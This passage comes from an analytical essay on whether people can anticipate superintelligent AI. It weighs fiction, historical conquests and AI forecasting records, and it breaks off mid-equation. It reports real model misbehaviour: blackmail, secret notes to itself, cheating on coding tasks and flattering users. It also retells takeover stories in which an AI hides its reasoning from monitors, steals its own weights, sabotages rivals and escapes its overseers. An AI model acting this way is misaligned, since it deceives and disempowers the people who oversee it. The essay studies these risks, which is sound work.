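Pachocki reports that OpenAI has tried not to train the chain of thought, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there, but that the chain of thought is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and solving problems without writing anything down. This last change worries overseers because it leaves them less to read, even if the model's thinking is no stranger than before.

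Other researchers have looked for likeness by comparing models with each other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each captioned picture, they listed the others that each model represented as most similar, then measured how much the vision and language models' lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, although the two kinds of model had learned from different types of data. Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The overlap was still small, with a best score of about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this reflected strong alignment with a lot of noise or much weaker alignment.

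Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a system that translates one text model's internal representations into another's without any matched examples. The translations came very close to the second model's own representations, which would hardly be possible if the two models organized meaning in unrelated ways. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity simply because they are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models.

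Agreement between models would make one model a better guide to the next, but it does not show that they agree with people. The agreement is also about facts and meanings, and two systems that agree on those could still have opposing goals.

AlphaZero, a chess program that never saw a human game, gives a better test of whether people can learn from a mind that did not learn from them. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that appeared in its own games but were not well explained by human games. They kept only those they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

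This is good evidence against the comparison with goldfish, since a goldfish can't be taught chess at all. But the researchers chose teachable concepts and taught them to four of the best players in the world. The experiment shows that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system uses in a narrow field, but not how much of the rest they could learn.

### Are the failures human or alien?

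AI models' failures are another source of evidence. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think reveal "alien drives". An early version of Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and left itself secret notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattered its users and fed the delusions of some. They argue that ordinary conversation cannot show whether a model has such drives, because a model that cared about people and one with odder motives would both be helpful there.

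Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is "distinctly human". People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. Such behaviour is rare in models, as it is in people. They compare suspecting a friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

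The comparison with the colleague assumes part of what is in dispute. People trust her cookies because they have long experience of human colleagues and know roughly what motivates them. Millions of people use AI every day, which gives them some comparable experience, and Barnett and colleagues are right to count that as evidence. But that experience is with systems that, as S.K. points out, could not survive without people or take over from them, so it does not show how an AI would act if it could do either.

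S.K. also disputes that the failures are humanlike. Some versions of ChatGPT and Claude developed a fascination with spirals that nobody has explained well. Grok's outburst followed a change to its standing instructions. According to the text S.K. quotes, they told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Hardly anyone would respond to that by adopting a Nazi persona. S.K. adds that even if AI drives were entirely human, that would be little comfort, given what the Nazis did.

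Both sides are partly right, because an AI can fail in familiar ways for unfamiliar reasons. Grok's insults came from human history, but they followed a short edit to its instructions, and a similar edit to a staff handbook would not change an employee's politics overnight. Human experience can therefore help overseers list the kinds of misconduct to look for, but it is much less useful for predicting what will trigger it.

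In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for discounting human-like behaviour. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in general, as though it had adopted a villain's character. Some people take this as a sign that models have human-like ideas of good and bad. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a language model moves easily between characters, that it does not become a sea captain by playing one, and that what matters is whatever selects the character.

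The distinction is reasonable but hard to test, because researchers see the character and have to infer the rest. Interpretability may eventually help. Until then, neither a friendly character nor a villainous one is strong evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions how much this matters. Alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could. But the essay argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. People work with guide dogs without knowing what it is like to be a dog, because they need to predict only a few things about how the dog will behave. They could likewise work with an AI that was strange inside, if it reliably stayed within its instructions. The argument depends on that reliability, and the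 Hugging Face agents did not stay within their instructions.

### Finding and checking

Overseers can sometimes check an AI's result without understanding how it thinks. In the seventeenth century, Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it was not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard to get that number. Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the factors. His audience could not have predicted them, but anyone who could multiply could check his answer without knowing how he found it.

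AI systems now produce mathematics that people can check in a similar way. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. This check does not require trusting the author or understanding how the author thinks, so it works equally well for proofs by humans and AIs. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is acceptable for the same reason, although nobody has read it.

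Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its stated assumptions, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to check those in the ordinary way, which is slow.

Outside mathematics, checking a result can be as hard as finding it, or harder. An engineer can test a new alloy in a laboratory within days, but a new drug needs years of trials, however quickly an AI designs it, and some side effects appear only after many people have taken it. If a superintelligence proposed a new constitution for a country, people could read all of it and still not know whether it would work until they had lived under it for decades.

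## What can stories and thought experiments show?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people often use fiction to picture one. Some of the best-known arguments about superhuman minds are stories. A story can make an abstract possibility much easier to grasp, but it can also make that possibility seem more likely than it is.

### Characters smarter than their authors

Vinge took Campbell's rejection letter as a warning to keep superhuman characters out of sight. Applied to fiction, Vinge's Principle becomes the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, which is Yudkowsky's wording in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* states a stricter rule, that a character cannot think anything the author cannot.

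Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a detective who seems cleverer than almost anyone. He could do this partly because, as The NESS (2021) points out, a mystery writer already knows who did it. The writer can plant a clue for the detective to notice later, and can choose only puzzles he knows how to solve. He also has more time than the detective. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Speed is therefore easier to write than deeper intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks such tricks can make a character only somewhat smarter than the author.

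Authors can also show only the results of a superhuman mind's thinking. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* complains that science fiction writers tend to skip the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own 1981 novella *True Names*, hackers fight a powerful AI for pages, but Vinge explains its origin in a few paragraphs at the end. It grew, unobserved, from a piece of an abandoned government program.

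Stories and thought experiments leave out much of what an overseer would want to know, including whether a plan would work. An author can declare that a clever-sounding plan works, but real plans that sound just as clever often fail. A fictional AI's success is therefore evidence only of what its author decided.

### Lem and Chiang

In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its strategy. One of them, GOLEM XIV, loses interest in strategy and instead lectures to scientists about human evolution and itself, then eventually falls silent. Lem wrote the lectures, so they contain only ideas he could think of. He makes them believable as the work of a greater mind by having GOLEM simplify its thoughts for a human audience.

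The book makes it easy to imagine people understanding everything a machine tells them while learning little about the rest of its mind. It also shows a system whose goals differ from the ones its makers wanted. But Lem assumes that minds come in levels, with gaps between them that a lower mind cannot cross by study, and Hanson and Deutsch dispute this. He also assumes that a very intelligent machine would find human affairs dull, but a machine that depended on people for its electricity might take a close interest in them.

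The American writer Ted Chiang made a superhuman character the narrator of his story "Understand" (1991). Leon Greco receives an experimental hormone for brain damage caused by an accident. It makes him more intelligent than he was before the accident, and he takes more of it. Readers can follow his reasoning at first. Later he reports that he is designing a new language to think in, but Chiang never shows a sentence of it.

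Greco then meets Reynolds, another patient who has had the same treatment. Reynolds wants to save the world, while Greco cares mainly about understanding his own mind. Each understands the other far better than any ordinary person could, but they still fight to the death. Their conflict illustrates that intelligence need not bring agreement about goals. Chiang assumes that extra brain cells keep producing extra insight, and that enough insight gives a person control over almost anything, including other people's minds. Reynolds wins by speaking a single word, but the story is not evidence that this could happen.

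### Half a billion years in three days

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) avoids the problem of writing superhuman characters by making humans the fast minds. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Each change carries one bit. After a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived and the flickering stops. The bits form a grid, like a frame of a film, and the next frame arrives ten years later. People use the time between frames to work out the physics of the world the film shows.

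Millennia later the humans realize that rather dim aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock", and that the humans' universe is probably a simulation on the aliens' computer. They study the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing internet access and break into their networks. They then trick one alien into mixing some vials that came in the post, which produces the first of a series of microscopic machines. The aliens never suspect anything, and all this takes three days for them and half a billion years for the humans.

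The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its overseers. Readers who would struggle to imagine how an AI could get out of a box can easily imagine what they would do themselves, given enough time. They can also easily see why the aliens don't know what is happening, since the aliens see only a short, innocent conversation.

But the story gives the humans an extraordinary amount of time. To fit half a billion years into three days, they must think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. If they thought ten million times faster, which is the ratio Bostrom gave between the speeds of a processor and a neuron, they would have about 82,000 years, and at 1,000 times faster they would have eight. Three days is also optimistic for the orders, the deliveries and the mixing, because the aliens' laboratories and postal service run at alien speed however fast the humans think.

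Yudkowsky's stated moral is that people greatly underestimate how much a mind could infer from a little data. He says that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple. The story doesn't establish this, since its humans already had Einstein's work and centuries of mathematics when the stars began to flicker. The footage also couldn't confirm the theory, because Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple's fall differ by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect.

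### Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company named Galvanic has Sable work on hard math problems for 16 hours, running on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that AI companies use. Overnight, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic's monitoring can't recognize, and Sable sees that it could achieve more if it were free. It repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems so that the next round of training will reinforce them in all its future copies.

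Once customers are using Sable, its copies start to cooperate. They steal the file that contains Sable's internal numbers, run an unmonitored copy, and sabotage competing AI projects. Sable then designs a virus that causes cancer. The survivors depend on its copies to design their treatments and on robots to replace dead workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finds a way to make itself smarter without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

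The Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how an AI could need people for years and still gain power over them, because they have good reasons to give it more work. It also assumes several abilities that leading models lacked when the book came out. AI in Context's comparison of the scenario with its own video version lists some of them, including long-term memory like a person's and "parallel scaling", which means Sable thinks better the more chips it runs on at once.

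The story depends heavily on parallel scaling. By the book's calculation, Sable's night of thinking would take a person about 14,000 years, at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day. But the thinking is divided among 200,000 chips, so each chip does only about a month of it. For the story to work, Sable must be much more like one person who remembers all 14,000 years of work than like 200,000 people who have each worked for a month.

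AI in Context's version drops this assumption. In it, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a larger version of current models. Retelling a story without one of its assumptions is a useful way to check whether the plot needs that assumption, though the retelling is still fiction.

### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky himself warned against treating stories as evidence. He wrote that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people brought up films such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. They reasoned as though the events had happened on some other planet, even though they didn't believe the films were prophecies. He once made the same mistake when somebody cited a character in a Vinge novel to show that linking brains to computers would not make people much smarter. Yudkowsky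 indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character did not exist.

His main objection is that a forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes, while a storyteller has to pick one. Storytellers also pick what audiences enjoy. Bostrom had asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction might be more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat robots, but it would make a dull film. We therefore can't learn how often machines would rebel in reality by counting how often they rebel in fiction.

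A story can still show that a possibility is coherent. *That Alien Message*, for example, describes steps by which an AI that can only exchange messages might affect the physical world. Anyone who claims this could never happen has to say which step would fail. The story can refute that claim, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

Adding detail to a story makes that particular story less likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. With ten such steps it is about 11%.

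People often feel that adding detail makes a scenario more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although its scenario was only one of the ways relations could end. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

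The same arithmetic applies to reassuring stories. If a good future depends on five things going right, each with an 80% chance, its chance is only about 33%. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, notes that sceptics sometimes chain together reasons why dangerous AI might take a long time. He thinks this kind of argument is reasonable, but that it can't easily bring the chance of disaster within a decade below 5 to 10%. He offers this figure as a judgement, without a calculation.

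### One route among many

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their story will not come true as written. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they say that every detail gives a story another chance to be wrong, and that they chose this setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They offer other openings, including one in which AI improves gradually, with no breakthrough, until many AIs together could push people aside. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that a faster version would have felt less plausible to readers, though they think events could move that fast. They are more confident about the ending, which the If Anyone Builds It website calls their "actual best guess". They compare this to predicting that the chess engine Stockfish will win without predicting its moves.

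This is a reasonable defence, because 33% was the chance of one route, and several routes can lead to the same ending. Suppose every route needs the same first two steps: an AI acquires harmful goals, and it becomes able to overpower people. At 80% each, the chance of both is 64%. If there are then three independent ways to complete the remaining three steps, each with a 51% chance, the overall chance of reaching the ending is about 57%.

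A critic who rules out one of the three ways reduces this only to 49%. But a critic who shows that one of the shared steps has a 10% chance, not 80%, reduces it to about 7%, and adding more ways would hardly raise it. So it is fair to dismiss an objection to how Sable steals a file, since Sable could steal it some other way, but not an objection to something that every version of the story needs.

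Alexander's complaint about parallel scaling is partly an objection of this second kind. He thinks the authors invented a technique that produces exactly the sudden change that they expect and more moderate researchers doubt. He writes that they should argue for it if they consider it likely, and that they had no need to include it otherwise. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which companies gradually hand control to AI because it makes economic sense. He also finds Sable's adventures needlessly dramatic. Each twist does make that exact plot less likely, but sounding normal doesn't make a story more likely to come true.

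Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the scenario relies heavily on a fast jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book barely defends. She thinks the details matter because they support different policies. If AI improves continuously, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that Sable, the story's AI, was deliberately written to be unable to improve itself much until people have already lost control. This is true, but Sable still goes from a monitored laboratory system to a secret conspirator in one night, so the story includes a sudden change even without rapid self-improvement. A better argument in the reply, which doesn't depend on the story, is that however gradual progress is, practice on AIs that could not take over the world is not experience with one that could.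 Collier can answer that the practice may still be enough, and the story cannot show how much of it would carry over.

Other critics object to how much of the book consists of stories. Barnett and colleagues observe that nearly every chapter contains or opens with a fable. The chapter on why AIs would develop unwanted goals has about 800 words of conversation between aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary chatbot, but cites almost no research on real models. Transformer's reviewer found the parables often effective, but also wanted much more of the growing evidence from existing systems. The book's online supplement discusses some of that evidence.

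Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow growth would do little to protect people who tried to enslave dragons, because the grown dragons would act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues single out this comparison, objecting that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The comparison shows that slow growth is not enough if the young dragons hide their hostility and their owners learn nothing useful from raising them. But whether either condition holds for AI is in dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares could give their dragons any character they liked. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

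## What do the historical analogies show?

History has one advantage over fiction as evidence, because no author chose the outcome. Writers on superintelligence often compare its arrival to occasions when a powerful group met a weaker one, such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico. These comparisons may show that the weaker side would lose, or that it could not have anticipated what was coming. The two are easy to confuse, but an amateur boxer who fights the world champion, for example, will almost certainly lose and would expect to.

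### Cortés as a precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares use Mexico to argue for surprise. In a passage from their book that appears in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they guess that a superintelligence would attack with technology that people did not even think was possible. They compare this to "the Aztecs facing down guns". (The people of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, called themselves the Mexica.)

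*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a comparison between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army. An officer from that regiment could not have described a drone, but if he saw one at work he would soon realize that he was going to lose. The whole industrial world took about two hundred years to create the gap between the two armies, so the comparison assumes that a superintelligence could make similar advances before anyone responded.

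Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Mexico in 2020. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he argued that an AI might take over the world without godlike technology, because small European forces had conquered large regions with only a modest advantage. He gave three cases:

- Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people.
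- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting and held him hostage.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubted that technology alone could explain this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had practised conquest elsewhere and their opponents had never met anything like them. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, so Kokotajlo had to suggest that greater intelligence might give it the same advantage.

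Kokotajlo also considered whether he had cherry-picked his cases, and replied that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and that he had predicted a third case would exist before he heard of Afonso. That prediction was a good precaution, but he also wrote that the conquistadors had not had many failures, which understates their failures. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so he could not close the Red Sea to rival traders. In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition to Yucatán, and its leader died of his wounds. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", which is still true, but three successes don't show how often a small force would succeed.

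### What the Mexica knew

In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend argues that the popular story that the Mexica mistook Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return that year, is a myth. If true, the story would be a striking example of people failing to understand a more powerful opponent. But Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god, and the complete story first appeared in the 1560s. The Mexica did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony, and the Mexica had no word for people from Spain.

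Townsend also explains that the tales of omens that supposedly foretold the conquest were written down by the sons and grandsons of the city's priests and nobles, the people others might blame for not having seen it coming.

The actual response of Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, looks more like the work of an intelligence service. After the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, he had people watch the sea. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. His messengers were in every town the Spaniards visited. By the time the Spaniards reached the capital, he had heard about their standard sermon so often that he asked them not to give it again.

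Moctezuma offered the Spaniards yearly tribute to go away, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed. By the time they approached Tenochtitlan, he knew that they won battles on open ground. He might have overwhelmed them with numbers, but Townsend argues that the losses would have ruined him politically, because his subjects put up with Mexica rule in return for peace. She infers his reasons from his actions, since no record of his private thoughts survives.

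His warriors learned quickly too. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags so the Spaniards could not aim at them. When they captured a cannon, they had neither the skill nor the ammunition to use it, so they sank it in the lake. They seem to have found some Spanish technology funny. One account describes the Spaniards building a catapult that threw its stone almost straight up, and then quarrelling about it.

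The Mexica could work out a good deal about the Spaniards' methods, but they knew much less about where the Spaniards came from, what they ultimately wanted and how many more would follow. Moctezuma asked priests and scholars to search their books for an answer, but they found nothing. Only one man gave a useful answer, that these were scouts and others would come. Europeans were already exhibiting Aztec treasures in Brussels in 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

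The Mexica were disastrously wrong about the Spaniards' goals because they lacked information, not because they were unable to understand them. One reliable informant from Cuba could have told them much of what they needed to know. Overseers of an AI might likewise understand its methods but be wrong about its goals.

### Surprise, technology or politics?

Townsend thinks technology mattered most, and that some Spanish expedition was bound to defeat the Mexica eventually. Steel armour protected the Spaniards from most arrows, and three horses could turn a dangerous situation into a rout. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that guns would turn out to matter less than armour, horses and steel weapons.

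Ships may have mattered more than any of these. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. They let Cortés replace his losses and helped him keep his allies. After the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many allies left. By Cortés's account, the allies came back just after he received news of another ship.

Cortés's allies were essential. He counted about 900 Spaniards before the final siege, while Kokotajlo puts the allied warriors at between 80,000 and 200,000, so at most about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

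Matthew Restall went further in a later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to a review by Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall argues that the leaders of Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Mexica, chose the Spaniards' route to Tenochtitlan and planned a massacre along the way, which historians usually blame on Cortés. In this account, neither Cortés nor his captains controlled the final siege. HistoryNet quotes Restall calling Cortés "a mediocre captain".

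If Restall is right, much of the cunning that Kokotajlo credits to the Spaniards belonged to their allies. The main evidence for Cortés's cunning is his own letters, and he had reasons to exaggerate. He had launched the expedition without permission, and his king could legally annex only territory that submitted willingly or lost a just war. Cortés therefore claimed that Moctezuma had submitted at once, and claimed to have taken him prisoner a week later. Townsend thinks Cortés did not take him prisoner until about five months after that, when a rival Spanish army arrived and Cortés had little left to lose.

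Technology and politics are hard to separate here. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them, and Townsend argues that they changed sides because they had seen what Spanish cavalry could do to their villages. But Spanish weapons would not have been enough in 1521 without tens of thousands of allies who wanted to defeat the Mexica. There is no way to test whether a later expedition could have won without them.

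Readers of Kokotajlo's post, including Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, objected that he had neglected disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three histories. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, so it cannot explain how Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in 1519. But it killed Moctezuma's successor and many others before the siege. It also killed the Spaniards' allies, which is one reason to doubt that it decided the war. The epidemic may have been the least predictable event of the conquest, and the Spaniards did not foresee it either.

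Surprise made the most difference in Peru. The Inca emperor Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because he did not expect 168 men to attack him in the middle of his own army. Pizarro's plan resembled what Cortés had done in Mexico, and Atahualpa might have guessed what was coming if someone had brought him that news. The example is less reassuring for people facing the first superintelligence, because they would have no earlier case to hear about.

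### Apes, children and colonial Australia

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem". Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but gorillas now survive only if people let them. Russell asks whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with orangutans. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, without wishing the animals harm.

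Other animal comparisons are only about strength. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) describes a minor bite from his pet rabbit and observes that a tiger would have killed him. People keep pets they can physically restrain, and he thinks humans are about to lose the equivalent advantage in intelligence. But anyone can predict why a tiger in the living room would be dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show that a superintelligence would be hard to anticipate.

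Orangutans indeed could not have guessed that people would clear a forest to grow palm oil. But Hanson's reply to the goldfish comparison applies here too, because people, unlike orangutans, can discuss abstract ideas. Orangutans also did not build humans and had no chance to test or retrain them. Russell uses this difference when he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give the machines a reason to accept correction.

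Human intelligence took a long time to give us our present power over other apes. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were few and had simple tools. They became more powerful as their knowledge and population grew. An AI might increase its knowledge and numbers much faster, but we can't infer how fast from the history of apes.

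*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, favors comparing overseers to small children trying to outwit their parents. Children lie to one parent about what the other said, without realizing that parents can text each other. A five-year-old with superglue all over his hands is amazed that anyone knows who spilled it. He can predict that his parents will be cross, but he can't judge whether his plan will work, and overseers might have the same trouble with the safeguards they design for a smarter system. The comparison is less apt in that parents normally love their children, whereas whether a superintelligence would care about people is one of the main things in dispute.

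Writers on AI also cite the British colonization of Australia. When eleven ships arrived in 1788 to found a penal colony near Sydney, the local people had some reason to expect the visitors to leave, because Captain Cook's crew had stayed nearby for about a week in 1770 and then sailed away. The colonists stayed, and smallpox killed many of the local people the following year. Pemulwuy, a Bidjigal man, led raids on the settlers' farms until a colonist shot him in 1802.

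The settlers took more than a century to occupy the rest of the continent. Many Aboriginal communities learned what settlement would mean before it reached them but still could not stop it. Australia is therefore a good example of how people can gradually lose control to opponents whose aims they have come to understand.

### Foreseeing a new technology

The conquests are examples of people trying to understand strangers. Overseers of AI also have to anticipate the effects of a technology, and people have a mixed record of forecasting such effects.

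In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the world's leading authorities on the atom, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and was annoyed by it. He soon thought of a way Rutherford could be wrong. If a neutron split an atom and this released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 atoms would be splitting, enough to release an enormous amount of energy.

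Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the methods he knew, which used more energy than they produced. Szilard foresaw the chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he expected it to make bombs possible. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes a war with atomic bombs. But his experiments failed to find a suitable element. In December 1938 he suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent, although German chemists had split uranium a few days earlier.

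Russell uses this story to warn against assuming that a breakthrough in AI won't happen. The story is also evidence against the event horizon thesis, since Szilard predicted the most important consequence of a discovery before anyone made it. However, in 1933 other people could not easily tell that Szilard was right and Rutherford was wrong, and even Szilard had almost given up by 1938.

Biologists had more success persuading each other to prepare. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to match the precautions for each type of experiment to its estimated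 danger, and to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The American government issued guidelines the next year, then relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than feared.

The scientists at Asilomar prepared for a whole class of accidents without having to predict a particular one. But the bacteria were not trying to get around the precautions, and only a few laboratories could do the work. Nobody knows whether the precautions prevented a disaster.

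Many other predicted disasters have not happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as things people expected to destroy civilization, and suggests that a common social pattern is behind these fears. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that industrial civilization would end when the coal ran out. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Both predictions underestimated new technology, such as oil and high-yielding crops. Unpredictable inventions can prove a forecast of disaster wrong as easily as a reassuring forecast.

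The list is weaker evidence about extinction than it seems. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The list also mixes popular fears with scientific forecasts. Climate scientists did not generally predict that the planet would soon be too hot for human life, and their predictions of how much it would warm have been fairly accurate. Palladium accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

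### Three questions for any analogy

It is easy to answer one analogy with another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, which cannot improve or copy themselves. Kraus observes that somebody could reply that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while AI so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Three questions help to decide how much weight a comparison can bear:

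1. Which feature of the historical case produced the outcome?
2. Would a superintelligence share that feature?
3. How did the writer choose the cases?

The Spaniards in Mexico received important reinforcements, and an AI might well do the same by copying itself onto more computers. The Spaniards also faced a divided opposition. Kokotajlo imagines a similar case, in which people with AI advisers defeat other people and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The Spaniards' experience of earlier conquests is harder to apply to AI. So is the Mexica's ignorance of where the Spaniards came from, because people know who builds AI systems and where most of them run.

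A 2026 essay, written with extensive help from AI, collects historical precedents for thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong. Its examples of a more capable agent taking power include Cortés, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023.

Not all of these outcomes were due to greater intelligence. A landowner released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, and they spread across much of the continent because they bred quickly and had few effective predators. The colonists were far more intelligent than the rabbits and still failed to foresee this. An AI that could copy itself might share the rabbits' advantage even if it were not especially clever. Altman returned to OpenAI because more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign and investors pressured the board.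 A company that depended as heavily on an AI might find it just as hard to remove. But the board could have learned how the staff felt by asking them, so the episode does not show that a superintelligence would be unpredictable.

The essay's cases were also chosen because the newcomers or the stronger side won. It includes the Bolsheviks, who took over Petrograd in 1917 by seizing telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations, but not the Spartacist uprising of January 1919, in which revolutionaries occupied newspaper offices in Berlin and government forces defeated them within about a week. Some of the successes it includes were limited. Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges, is one of its examples of a hidden plan that operators could not detect in time, but security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and Iran soon replaced the broken machines. These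 cases show that small or hidden forces have sometimes done enormous damage, but estimating how often they succeed would require counting the failures as well.

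## How well have people anticipated the AI systems built so far?

Researchers have been making predictions about AI for decades, and many have now come true or failed. This record bears more directly on superintelligence than any conquest does. Researchers can forecast a new model's average performance on text very accurately. They are worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, and some model behaviors have surprised almost everyone.

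### Average performance

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The average loss over a large amount of text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training. Researchers describe this fall with equations called scaling laws.

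OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

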